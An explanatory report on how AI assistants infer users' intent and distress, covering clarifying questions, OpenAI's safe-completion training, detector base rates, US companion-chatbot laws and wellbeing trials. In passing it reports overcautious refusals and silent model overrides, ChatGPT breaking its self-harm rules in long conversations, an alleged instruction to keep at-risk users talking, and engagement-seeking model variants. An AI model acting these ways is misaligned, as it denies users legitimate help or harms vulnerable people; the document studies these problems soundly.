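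A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the reply enough to justify the user's effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this rule. The system generates several possible intents, estimates how well it could serve each one before and after an answer, and subtracts the user's effort in reading and replying from the expected improvement.

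Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the student wants a finished essay and a 40 per cent chance that the student wants help writing one. The right kind of help scores 10 points and the wrong kind scores 0. Acting at once on the more likely guess scores 6 points on average. If asking first loses 1 point and the student answers truthfully, the assistant scores 9. But if the student can correct a wrong guess with a loss of only 2 points, acting at once scores an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, and asking is no longer worthwhile.

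In simulated household tasks, the system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also did better than a system that always asked. This is decent evidence for weighing whether a question is worth asking, instead of asking whenever the model is uncertain, though simulated users can't show how annoying real users would find the questions.

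*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a less obvious drawback in an experiment with 180 human participants. The participants were given everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing a recommendation that respected their answers. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the listed requirements.

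| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed response unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because the recommendations fitted their stated preferences. But they accepted more of the flawed ones too. For instance, someone asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves was more likely to overlook a delivery date after the deadline. The effect was strongest where the error concerned a matter the assistant had asked about. A user's feeling of being understood is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has understood them, and asking a question can make the user less likely to notice the assistant's mistakes.

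An assistant can sometimes avoid interrupting the user by setting out more than one interpretation of the request and answering each. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explores this approach. It works well for a short factual question but would be tedious for an essay.

### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

Clarifying questions are least useful when a model is unsure whether a user intends harm, because the user may lie. OpenAI has partly avoided this problem by changing what its models have to judge. Its earlier safety training taught models to comply or refuse based largely on the intent implied by a request's wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of two prompts for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded prompt in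 full and refused the more suspicious one, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in either case.

Under the newer method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, the model tries to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. A request with both innocent and dangerous uses may get a general explanation without the operational details. During training, separate models score each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

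r = h × s

A fully helpful answer that clearly breaks the safety policy scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A safe general explanation, or a refusal with useful alternatives, might score 0.6. The scoring therefore favors responses that are both useful and safe, whoever is asking.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent. Safety stayed similar on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the old one. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old model's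 in 30 per cent. GPT-5 also did better than o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The company ran these tests on its own models, and a model did much of the grading. The labels "harmless", "unclear" and "malicious" were based only on the prompts, so nobody knows what the people who wrote them were planning. This matters less for this method than it would for a detector of bad intentions, because an evaluator can check an answer for dangerous detail without knowing anything about the user.

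Safe-completions reduce but do not remove the need to infer a user's purpose. A model should still refuse if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even where the information would otherwise be allowed. The helpfulness score also covers support for the user's "underlying well-being and goals", which the model has to infer. Deciding how much detail is too much requires estimating who is likely to ask and what they could do with the answer. This judgement about a population is easier to check than one about a single stranger, but it means an honest expert, such as a licensed fireworks technician, may get only a general answer because someone else could misuse a full one.

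*ALTSTEER* (2026) combines the two approaches. It leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### When a guess is good enough

People also act on guesses about intent. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared human and model behaviour and found that people don't often ask for clarification when language is ambiguous. Much of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, because leaving things out saves time. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. Requiring an assistant to confirm every interpretation would be unreasonable, since a competent colleague wouldn't do so.

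But a colleague often knows more than an assistant, which may have only a single message. The sister of the woman asking about her husband's phone may know whether the marriage is happy, and can ask tomorrow how things turned out. Acting first also works only if somebody notices the mistake. In the essay example, acting at once was worth 9.2 points because the student would correct a wrong guess. If only half of such students noticed the error, the value would fall to 7.6, and asking first would be worthwhile again.

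How accurate a guess has to be therefore depends on what happens when it is wrong. A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right is good enough for choosing the tone of an email that the user will read before sending, but not for sending the email. It would be a very poor basis for reporting someone to the police.

The assistant can often choose a reply that doesn't depend much on the guess. It could tell the woman how to make a lost phone ring and how couples can agree to share their locations, without explaining how to track someone secretly. That would help if the phone was lost under a sofa or her husband was late in a storm, and would give little help to someone who wanted to control him. It would help the woman in hiding less, and she would need to say more about her situation before the assistant could offer the right help.

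## Detecting distress

A woman hiding from a violent husband may be terrified and still calmly ask where his phone is. A system that searched her message for distress would find none. Whether this is a mistake depends on what "distress" means, and clinicians, developers and legislators use the word to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of distress

Felt distress is the suffering a person experiences, and expressed distress is suffering that a message conveys to a competent reader. A clinical condition, such as major depression or mania, is a pattern of symptoms that meets a diagnostic standard. Imminent risk is a serious chance that someone will soon come to harm. Low and colleagues report that counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American charity that offers counselling by text message, ask suicidal people about the next 48 hours.

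Distress, disorder and danger often occur without one another. Mania, for example, is a disorder that can feel wonderful. Someone whose mother has just died may feel and express great distress without having a disorder or being in any danger.

Each meaning also calls for a different criterion. Outside readers can judge reasonably well what a message expresses. Checking for felt distress requires self-report, and checking for a clinical condition requires an interview. Imminent risk is the hardest to check because it is a forecast. If a counsellor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a caller will attempt suicide that night, and the caller doesn't, the counsellor may still have been right. If she sends an ambulance, nobody can know whether the caller would have made an attempt without it.

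Three invented people write to an assistant. A novelist asks for help with a character's farewell letter. A fifteen-year-old writes, "If I have to sit through this wedding I will literally die." A man who intends to kill himself on Friday writes, "Hello, could you tell me how to transfer my dog's registration to my sister? I'd like it done this week. Thank you."

| | Expressed distress | Felt distress | Clinical condition | Imminent risk |
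|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Strong, but it is the character's | None | None | None |
| Teenager | Strong if taken literally | Boredom at most | None | None |
| Man with the dog | None | Perhaps little, now that he has decided | Perhaps | High |

A model that can recognise fiction and exaggeration should usually interpret the novelist and the teenager correctly. It will sometimes be wrong, because people in danger may present their own thoughts as a story or a joke to see how others react. The man's message is harder to interpret because almost everyone who sends it is moving abroad or finding the dog a better home, and the words alone don't distinguish him from them. A system could recognise his situation only from something he had said earlier or from his answer to a follow-up question.

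### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI, which published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. The exact wording matters.

| OpenAI's wording | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" | 0.15% | – |
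| "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent" | – | 0.05% |
| "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures are all counts of signs of distress, so the suicide figure could include a novelist and would miss the man with the dog. The categories also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

People who repeat the numbers tend to drop the qualifications. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups. These estimates help convey the scale, but the article also described the suicide figure as the share of users who "express suicidal intent", which is a stronger claim than saying that they show explicit indicators of potential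 intent.

OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 0.10 per cent of users write about suicidal plans, and that a system detects 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else. The reported rate would be 0.15 per cent. If a slightly broader definition doubled the false alarms to 0.14 per cent of everyone else, the reported rate would rise to 0.22 per cent, although nothing about the users had changed.

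In the same publication, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious situations agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were judging whether the model's reply was desirable, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well a person or a model can identify the user's state. Two clinicians might approve the same gentle reply although one suspects mania and the other thinks the user needs a night's sleep, or they might agree about the mania and disagree about the reply. The rate of agreement is also not especially high. If each reviewer approved half of the replies, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

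More recent figures from developers measure the topic of a conversation rather than the user's distress. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites Anthropic's analysis of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, roughly 6 per cent of which involved personal guidance. A cheerful user choosing between two job offers would presumably count towards that share.

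The definition of distress can matter more than the accuracy of the detector. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21 per cent were about mental health. Under a loose definition, which required only that the subject came up, 4.90 per cent were, 23 times as many. The novelist's farewell letter could count under the loose definition but not under the strict one.

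### Why most alarms can be false

McBain and colleagues also published their classifier's accuracy, which can be used to work out how a similarly accurate classifier would perform on a much rarer condition. Two people labelled 370 of the conversations as related to mental health or not. They agreed on 94 per cent, with a kappa of 0.65, and a third person settled the 22 disagreements. Measured against these labels, the classifier flagged 87 per cent of the conversations about mental health (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest (a specificity of 95 per cent). Of the conversations it flagged, 67 per cent were about mental health (its positive predictive value). Applying Bayes' rule to these three figures, as in the scowl example, gives a base rate of about 10 per cent, or about 39 of the 370 conversations.

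Suppose a system with the same accuracy screened 100,000 users, of whom 150 (0.15 per cent) were in the state it was designed to detect. It would find about 131 of them. It would also flag 4,993 of the other 99,850 users, so only 2.5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's system. McBain and colleagues were looking for a common topic in conversations, while OpenAI was looking for rare signs among users and may make far fewer errors. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent also comes from a detector, so the true share could be higher or lower. However, OpenAI accepts the general point. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

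| Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 95% | 10% | about 67% |
| 87% | 95% | 1% | 15% |
| 87% | 95% | 0.15% | 2.5% |
| 87% | 99% | 0.15% | 12% |
| 87% | 99.9% | 0.15% | 57% |

When a condition is rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on specificity. Catching all 150 people instead of 131 would barely change the third row, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make most alarms correct.

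Developers can reduce false alarms by screening twice. In the example, the base rate is 2.5 per cent among the 5,123 people flagged, up from 0.15 per cent before screening. If a second check had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 31 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right, although the share of real cases caught would fall from 87 to 76 per cent. It is doubtful that the mistakes would be independent, because two language models may well misread the same joke.

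Accuracy measured on one set of conversations may not hold for another. The published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 test conversations (14 per cent), but it flagged only 4.90 per cent of the full collection, even under the loose definition. Either the sample contained unusually many conversations about mental health, or the label that the readers checked was not quite the one used for counting. In both cases, the 95 per cent figure may not apply to the whole collection, let alone to another company's users.

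### Checking detectors against clinicians

The study by McBain and colleagues used as its criterion the judgments of people who read the transcripts but had no contact with the users. Several other recent studies improved on this by using clinicians or trained counsellors, but it also matters what they were judging.

*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, a South Korean study by Kim, Son and colleagues, comes closest to a proper clinical standard. Three psychiatrists interviewed 101 adults receiving cancer care. During each interview, they scored 39 items from 0 to 3, such as psychiatric symptoms and how much these interfered with the patient's life. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the same items from the transcripts. Across 3,931 ratings, the models' intraclass correlations with the psychiatrists were between 0.82 and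 0.87. Another psychiatrist, who re-rated 30 of the cases, reached 0.91, so the models agreed with the original ratings nearly as well as a second expert did.

The criterion here is still someone else's judgement, but the psychiatrists had met the patients and could ask follow-up questions. This is good evidence that models can score symptoms from a psychiatric interview. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary chats, because people had been asked about their symptoms, as with the essays on depression, and the models received the passage in which each item came up.

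Base rates partly explain how useful the scores look. For clinically significant items, GPT-4o's sensitivity of 86 per cent and specificity of about 96 per cent were close to the chat-log classifier's. But 82 per cent of its flags were correct, largely because psychiatrists had rated 19 per cent of all items as significant.

Kim and colleagues also had a psychiatrist examine the cases where a model and the interviewer disagreed about whether an item was significant. Of GPT-4o's 248 disagreements, 97 arose from ambiguity in what the patient had said, and a more capable model might not do much better on those. Most of the clear errors for all three models came from misapplying the severity thresholds.

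Low and colleagues tested whether detectors recognise the full range of ways in which people express a problem. Psychologists call this content validity. The researchers took phrases that clinicians had rated as highly typical of a problem, such as "I'm a burden" for feeling like a burden, and counted how many each model recognised. One simple model compared each message with a single typical phrase. On Crisis Text Line conversations, it ranked a conversation about a given issue above one about something else 82 per cent of the time on average. But it recognised only 51 per cent of the typical phrases, and for one issue only 16 per cent. The ranking test missed this weakness because many of the phrases are rare in any random sample. GPT-4o, tested on Reddit posts, scored 91 per cent on the ranking and 94 per cent on the phrases.

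A second study used 49 known risk factors for suicide to predict which crisis conversations would end with a request for emergency services. Of the 2,358 test conversations, 206 did. Mentions of lethal means were the strongest predictor, followed by talk of overdose and other substance use, and by how much the person wrote compared with the counsellor. The first three-quarters of a conversation predicted the outcome about as well as the whole conversation, which could allow an earlier warning.

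This criterion measures a supervisor's decision about imminent risk, based largely on the same conversation, rather than the risk itself. A model could therefore do well by learning what alarms supervisors. The choice of cases also made the task easier. The comparison group was people who wanted to die but had no plan, means or timeframe, so it is not surprising that mentions of means separated the groups. The study left out people who had a plan but whom a counsellor managed to calm down. Supervisors probably find those cases the hardest to judge.

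Detectors can also be used to test chatbots. In one such test, VERA-MH, a language model judges whether a chatbot responds safely to a user who may be suicidal. To examine VERA-MH, Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, generated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. Spring Health, a mental-health company, employed both the researchers and the clinicians. The result supports using a model to grade chatbots, but the study couldn't test whether a model or clinician correctly inferred a person's state, because the users were simulated and the criterion was clinicians' opinion of the chatbot's behaviour.

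A secondary result is more relevant to detection. Clinicians read the conversations and estimated each simulated user's level of suicide risk, which the researchers had assigned. Their estimates matched the assigned level in 71.6 per cent of 208 ratings, and 53 of the 59 that didn't match were too low. The simulated users may have failed to convey the intended risk, or the clinicians may have missed it. A real person who holds back would produce the same pattern. According to the clinicians, the chatbots overlooked risk altogether in only 4 of 270 ratings. In 144 of the 270, however, the chatbot noticed a sign of risk but failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, which it might have learned by asking.

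Real conversations are better than simulated ones for testing a detector, if researchers can find the cases it missed. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Several of the researchers, including Stamatis, work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI. Ash's screening system uses a fast model to flag any message that might be relevant and a slower language model to check those flags. For the audit, a separate language model checked every conversation four times. Two clinical psychologists then read the transcripts in which it had detected possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm but the screening system had flagged nothing.

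They found no case of suicide risk in which the user had received no crisis information, and three such cases of self-harm. Those three were 0.38 per cent of the conversations the auditing model had flagged, which implies a total of roughly 790. This is a strong result for distress that users put into words. But the psychologists read only conversations the model had flagged, and for the second half of the sample it had to flag a conversation in at least three of its four readings instead of one. If neither system reacted to a message, no clinician saw it. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound on failures. How far the true number exceeds it depends on how many people in danger write like the man with the dog, which the audit can't show. That number may not be small, given how few people mentioned their suicidal thoughts even in essays about their own depression.

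### Laws that require detection

Legislators have begun regulating companion chatbots without waiting for better evidence. Twelve American states had passed laws on them by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly include protocols for users in crisis.

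New York's AI companion law has applied since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect when a user expresses suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan) or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. The definitions in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* (New York State Legislature) also mention algorithms that detect "human emotional signals" in text, whereas the European Commission's guidelines exclude written text from emotion recognition.

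The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a similar trigger. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation. Both laws therefore rely on users expressing distress. This is sensible, since a company can't respond to what nobody has told it, but it doesn't settle ambiguous cases, such as whether a teenager who says they will "literally die" at a wedding has expressed suicidal ideation. Newer laws in both states concentrate on children. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that the California law of that name, signed in September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. New York followed in October with limits on twelve kinds of companion feature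 for users under 18, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026).

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required data on how often suicidal ideation occurred and regular outside audits, but the final text requires neither.

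A count of referrals will be hard to interpret. In the example with 100,000 users, a system with 95 per cent specificity would issue 5,123 referrals and one with 99.9 per cent about 230, yet both would reach the same 131 people. A reader of the published data might conclude that the company with the first system had far more suicidal users, or that it took far better care of them.

Senate Bill 243 also says that operators "shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but doesn't define those methods. This requires more than the referral rule does, because ideation is something a person thinks, and clinicians normally measure it by asking. A company could show that its classifier agrees with psychologists who read the same transcripts, but that would mainly be evidence about what users express. To support a claim about ideation, the company would need to ask consenting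 users standard questions about suicidal thoughts soon after they chat, including users the system didn't flag.

Such a study would be expensive. In the same example, the less specific system misses about 20 people among the nearly 95,000 it doesn't flag, so researchers would have to question almost 5,000 of them to expect to find one. They could question fewer by focusing on people with other known risks and adjusting the results to account for that focus. They would also have to be ready to help anyone who said yes. The study would raise privacy concerns too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says that even routine detection may require operators to analyse and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. A validation study would add users' answers to direct questions about suicide.

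## Acting on inferred distress

Developers decide how their systems respond to signs of distress, except where state laws require crisis referrals. The responses range from a gentler tone, which a user may not notice, to a message telling a relative that the user may be in danger. A wrong guess does little harm if the system only changes its tone, but could do a lot if it contacts a relative.

### What ChatGPT and Claude do

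The table lists the responses to inferred distress that OpenAI had announced for ChatGPT by May 2026, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Response | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Supportive tone, no instructions for self-harm | Direct or indirect talk of self-harm |
| Encouragement to spend time with other people | Signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
| Suggestion to take a break | Very long use |
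| Details of a crisis line, such as 988 in the US | Expressed suicidal intent |
| Switch to another model | A sensitive or emotional topic |
| Alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account |
| Alert to a chosen adult | Talk of self-harm that human reviewers also find seriously worrying |
| Staff review, with a possible ban or report to the police | Apparent plans to harm someone else |

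The newest of these measures, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), is an alert to a chosen adult. An adult user nominates the contact, who has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case and usually aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without any of the user's chat with ChatGPT. OpenAI admits that such a message may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

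The feature was still hard to find in September 2026. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

Anthropic has published less detail about what Claude does. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported that Claude often referred people in counselling conversations to professionals. Anthropic had also begun working with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on appropriate referrals.

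### When a guess is good enough to act on

Let p be the probability that a flagged person really is in distress. If they are, acting brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If they aren't, acting has a cost C. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If a detector's alarms are right 2.5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier screening example, then of 1,000 people it flags, 25 are in danger and 975 are not. A developer could have the assistant gently ask them how they are, or take an intrusive step such as alerting a relative. The ratios below are invented.

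| | Gentle question | Intrusive step |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to cost (B to C) | 100 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Threshold for acting | 1/101, about 1% | 1/21, about 5% |
| Benefit to the 25 in danger | 2,500 | 500 |
| Cost to the other 975 | 975 | 975 |
| Net result | +1,525 | −475 |

The unit in each column is the harm done by taking that step with one person who didn't need it, so the two net results aren't comparable. An alert to a relative may well do more good than a question when the danger is real. Its ratio is lower because it also does much more harm when there is no danger, for example by exposing a private conversation to a parent or a controlling husband.

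So a detector whose alarms are wrong 39 times in 40 can justify asking the user but not alerting relatives. In practice, a developer with a poorly validated detector wouldn't know that only 2.5 per cent of its alarms were right. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people instead of 5, about 12 per cent of its alarms would be right, and alerting relatives would be justified. If it still wrongly flagged 5 per cent but only 50 people in 100,000 were in danger instead of 150, about 0.9 per cent of its alarms would be right. Asking would then do slightly more harm than good, while a policy of alerting relatives would do a great deal of harm.

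B also depends on whether the step works. Platformer pointed out that people can easily ignore a hotline number or a suggestion to take a break. If half the people in danger got nothing from the intrusive step, its ratio would fall to 10 to 1 and the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent.

### Asking the user

Asking also gives the developer better evidence for the next decision. Suppose that 15 of the 25 people in danger say yes when the assistant asks whether they are thinking of hurting themselves. Ten of the other 975 also say yes, perhaps as a joke. Of the 25 who say yes, 60 per cent are in danger, which is far above the threshold for the intrusive step. Of the 975 who say no, about 1 per cent are in danger, which is far below it.

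Asking users directly may produce useful answers, since most of the essay writers who had suicidal thoughts disclosed them only when asked in a questionnaire. A model's reading of the conversation is also a poor substitute for the user's own view of how serious their problem is. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the severity of the problem they had discussed with GPT-4o, and a language model rated it from the transcript. The two ratings correlated at only 0.35.

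People in danger can lie and say no, as ten did in the example, so an assistant should stay alert after a denial. The question also becomes less gentle if the assistant asks it every time someone mentions a bad day.

Trusted Contact asks users for permission in advance and lets them choose who will be alerted, which makes a false alarm less harmful. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that people in her peer-support groups had wanted to set up such a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, also a psychologist, doubted that it would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they often believe they are a burden to others. Human review should also raise the share of correct alerts, though reviewers can still misread a conversation that misled the software.

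### False alarms and missed cases

In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched them from the model they had chosen to another. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their own tolerance for risk. Users could not turn the switching off. The Decoder reported that neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, were getting overly cautious reactions to neutral statements.

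Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models temporarily and one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. He compared this switching to sending difficult problems to a reasoning model.

Part of the disagreement is about what a switch means. OpenAI first presented the routing as a safeguard for acute distress, but The Decoder noted that Turley's statement extended it to sensitive and emotional topics in general. So a switch didn't necessarily mean the software had judged the user unwell, although a user who suddenly got a careful, distant reply might reasonably think so. The two sides also seem to put different values on C. Changing models for one message may seem almost trivial to a developer, but not to someone who depends on a familiar tone to get through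 the day. The complaints don't show how often the software was wrong, because users who never noticed a switch, or were glad of it, had no reason to post.

The opposite complaint is that ChatGPT failed people in danger. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their teenage son Adam, who had asked ChatGPT for help, died by suicide. According to Platformer, their amended complaint of October 2025 alleges that the company shortened safety testing and weakened its self-harm safeguards to keep users engaged. It also alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. OpenAI expressed its "deepest sympathies" to the family.

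The alleged instruction concerns the action more than the inference, since a model could detect the danger correctly and still follow the instruction. There could be a decent reason for it, because a person in crisis may feel abandoned if a chatbot ends the conversation. But the instruction could also keep them talking to software when they need another person.

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted to failures of both kinds in a post prompted by what it called "recent heartbreaking cases". Its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content, so some that the company meant to block got through. And in very long conversations, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, then break its own rules many messages later. Better detection would fix only the first problem. To address the second, OpenAI trained its models further, and that October it estimated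 that they were over 95 per cent reliable in a test of difficult long conversations.

### Better replies

Most of OpenAI's published evidence that its changes worked is about what the model writes. In October 2025, the company compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models.

| | Fewer non-compliant replies in real use, against August's GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies in hard cases, against GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | Compliance in automated tests, August's GPT-5 and the update |
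|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

"Compliant" here means that a reply fits OpenAI's taxonomies, its written guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. Clinicians reviewed those guides, and a reply that avoids encouraging a delusion is very probably better than one that doesn't. But the figures don't measure what happened to the users afterwards, such as whether they called the hotline or switched to an app with weaker safeguards.

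One of OpenAI's own example replies fits the policy but is still open to question. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers warmly that it can't replace other people, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Casey Newton of Platformer objected that this invites a compliment and prolongs the conversation. The question may also be a sensible way to find out why the user avoids people. Which interpretation is right depends on what users do next, and a compliance score doesn't measure that.

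### Classifiers compared with self-reports

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared automated labels with what users reported. They built 25 classifiers, each using a language model to look for an emotional cue such as loneliness, affection or possible dependence, and ran them on more than three million conversations. They also had short survey responses from around 400 users. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend set off the classifiers more often. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test, since people who think of ChatGPT as a friend will naturally write to it as one.

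Participants in a four-week trial completed standard questionnaires, which allowed a harder test of the classifiers. People who reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and people with more social contact showed fewer. Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for participants' early reports of emotional dependence on ChatGPT or problematic use of it, the states that a warning about over-reliance is meant to address. Few participants may have been dependent after only a week, which would make any link hard to see, but the result gives little support to using such classifiers to decide who is too attached.

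Time spent is a cruder sign, and it is the one that prompts the suggestion to take a break. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer tended to socialise less by the end of the study than at the start, with a correlation of −0.22. That leaves about 95 per cent of the variation in social contact unexplained, so a long session is very weak evidence about any one person. It is still enough to justify a mild suggestion, which does almost no harm if it is unneeded.

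### What the trials found

The same trial tested whether the kind of chatbot affects people's wellbeing. OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

The first analysis suggested that voice users did better than text users who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT. But time spent was partly a result of the assigned condition, so holding it constant undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. The revised report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effects of the conditions on loneliness, social contact, dependence or problematic use. Heavier voluntary use was still associated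 with worse outcomes. As *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the extra use caused them, because the trial didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

A later, larger experiment found a clearer difference between effects on mood and effects on wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions improved mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones did. After a month, social health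 was the same in both groups, and so was emotional health, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way.

The results for attachment were different again. People found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Yet people who talked to them reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points) and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. A developer who measured wellbeing by either mood or eagerness to return would have concluded that these versions were good for people.

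Luettgau and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the short term. They had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a problem with health, work or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Wellbeing was slightly lower immediately after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby, but two to three weeks later the difference had disappeared. Between 6 and 8 per cent of participants got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, whatever they had talked about. Without the hobby group, this decline could have been mistaken for an effect of the advice.

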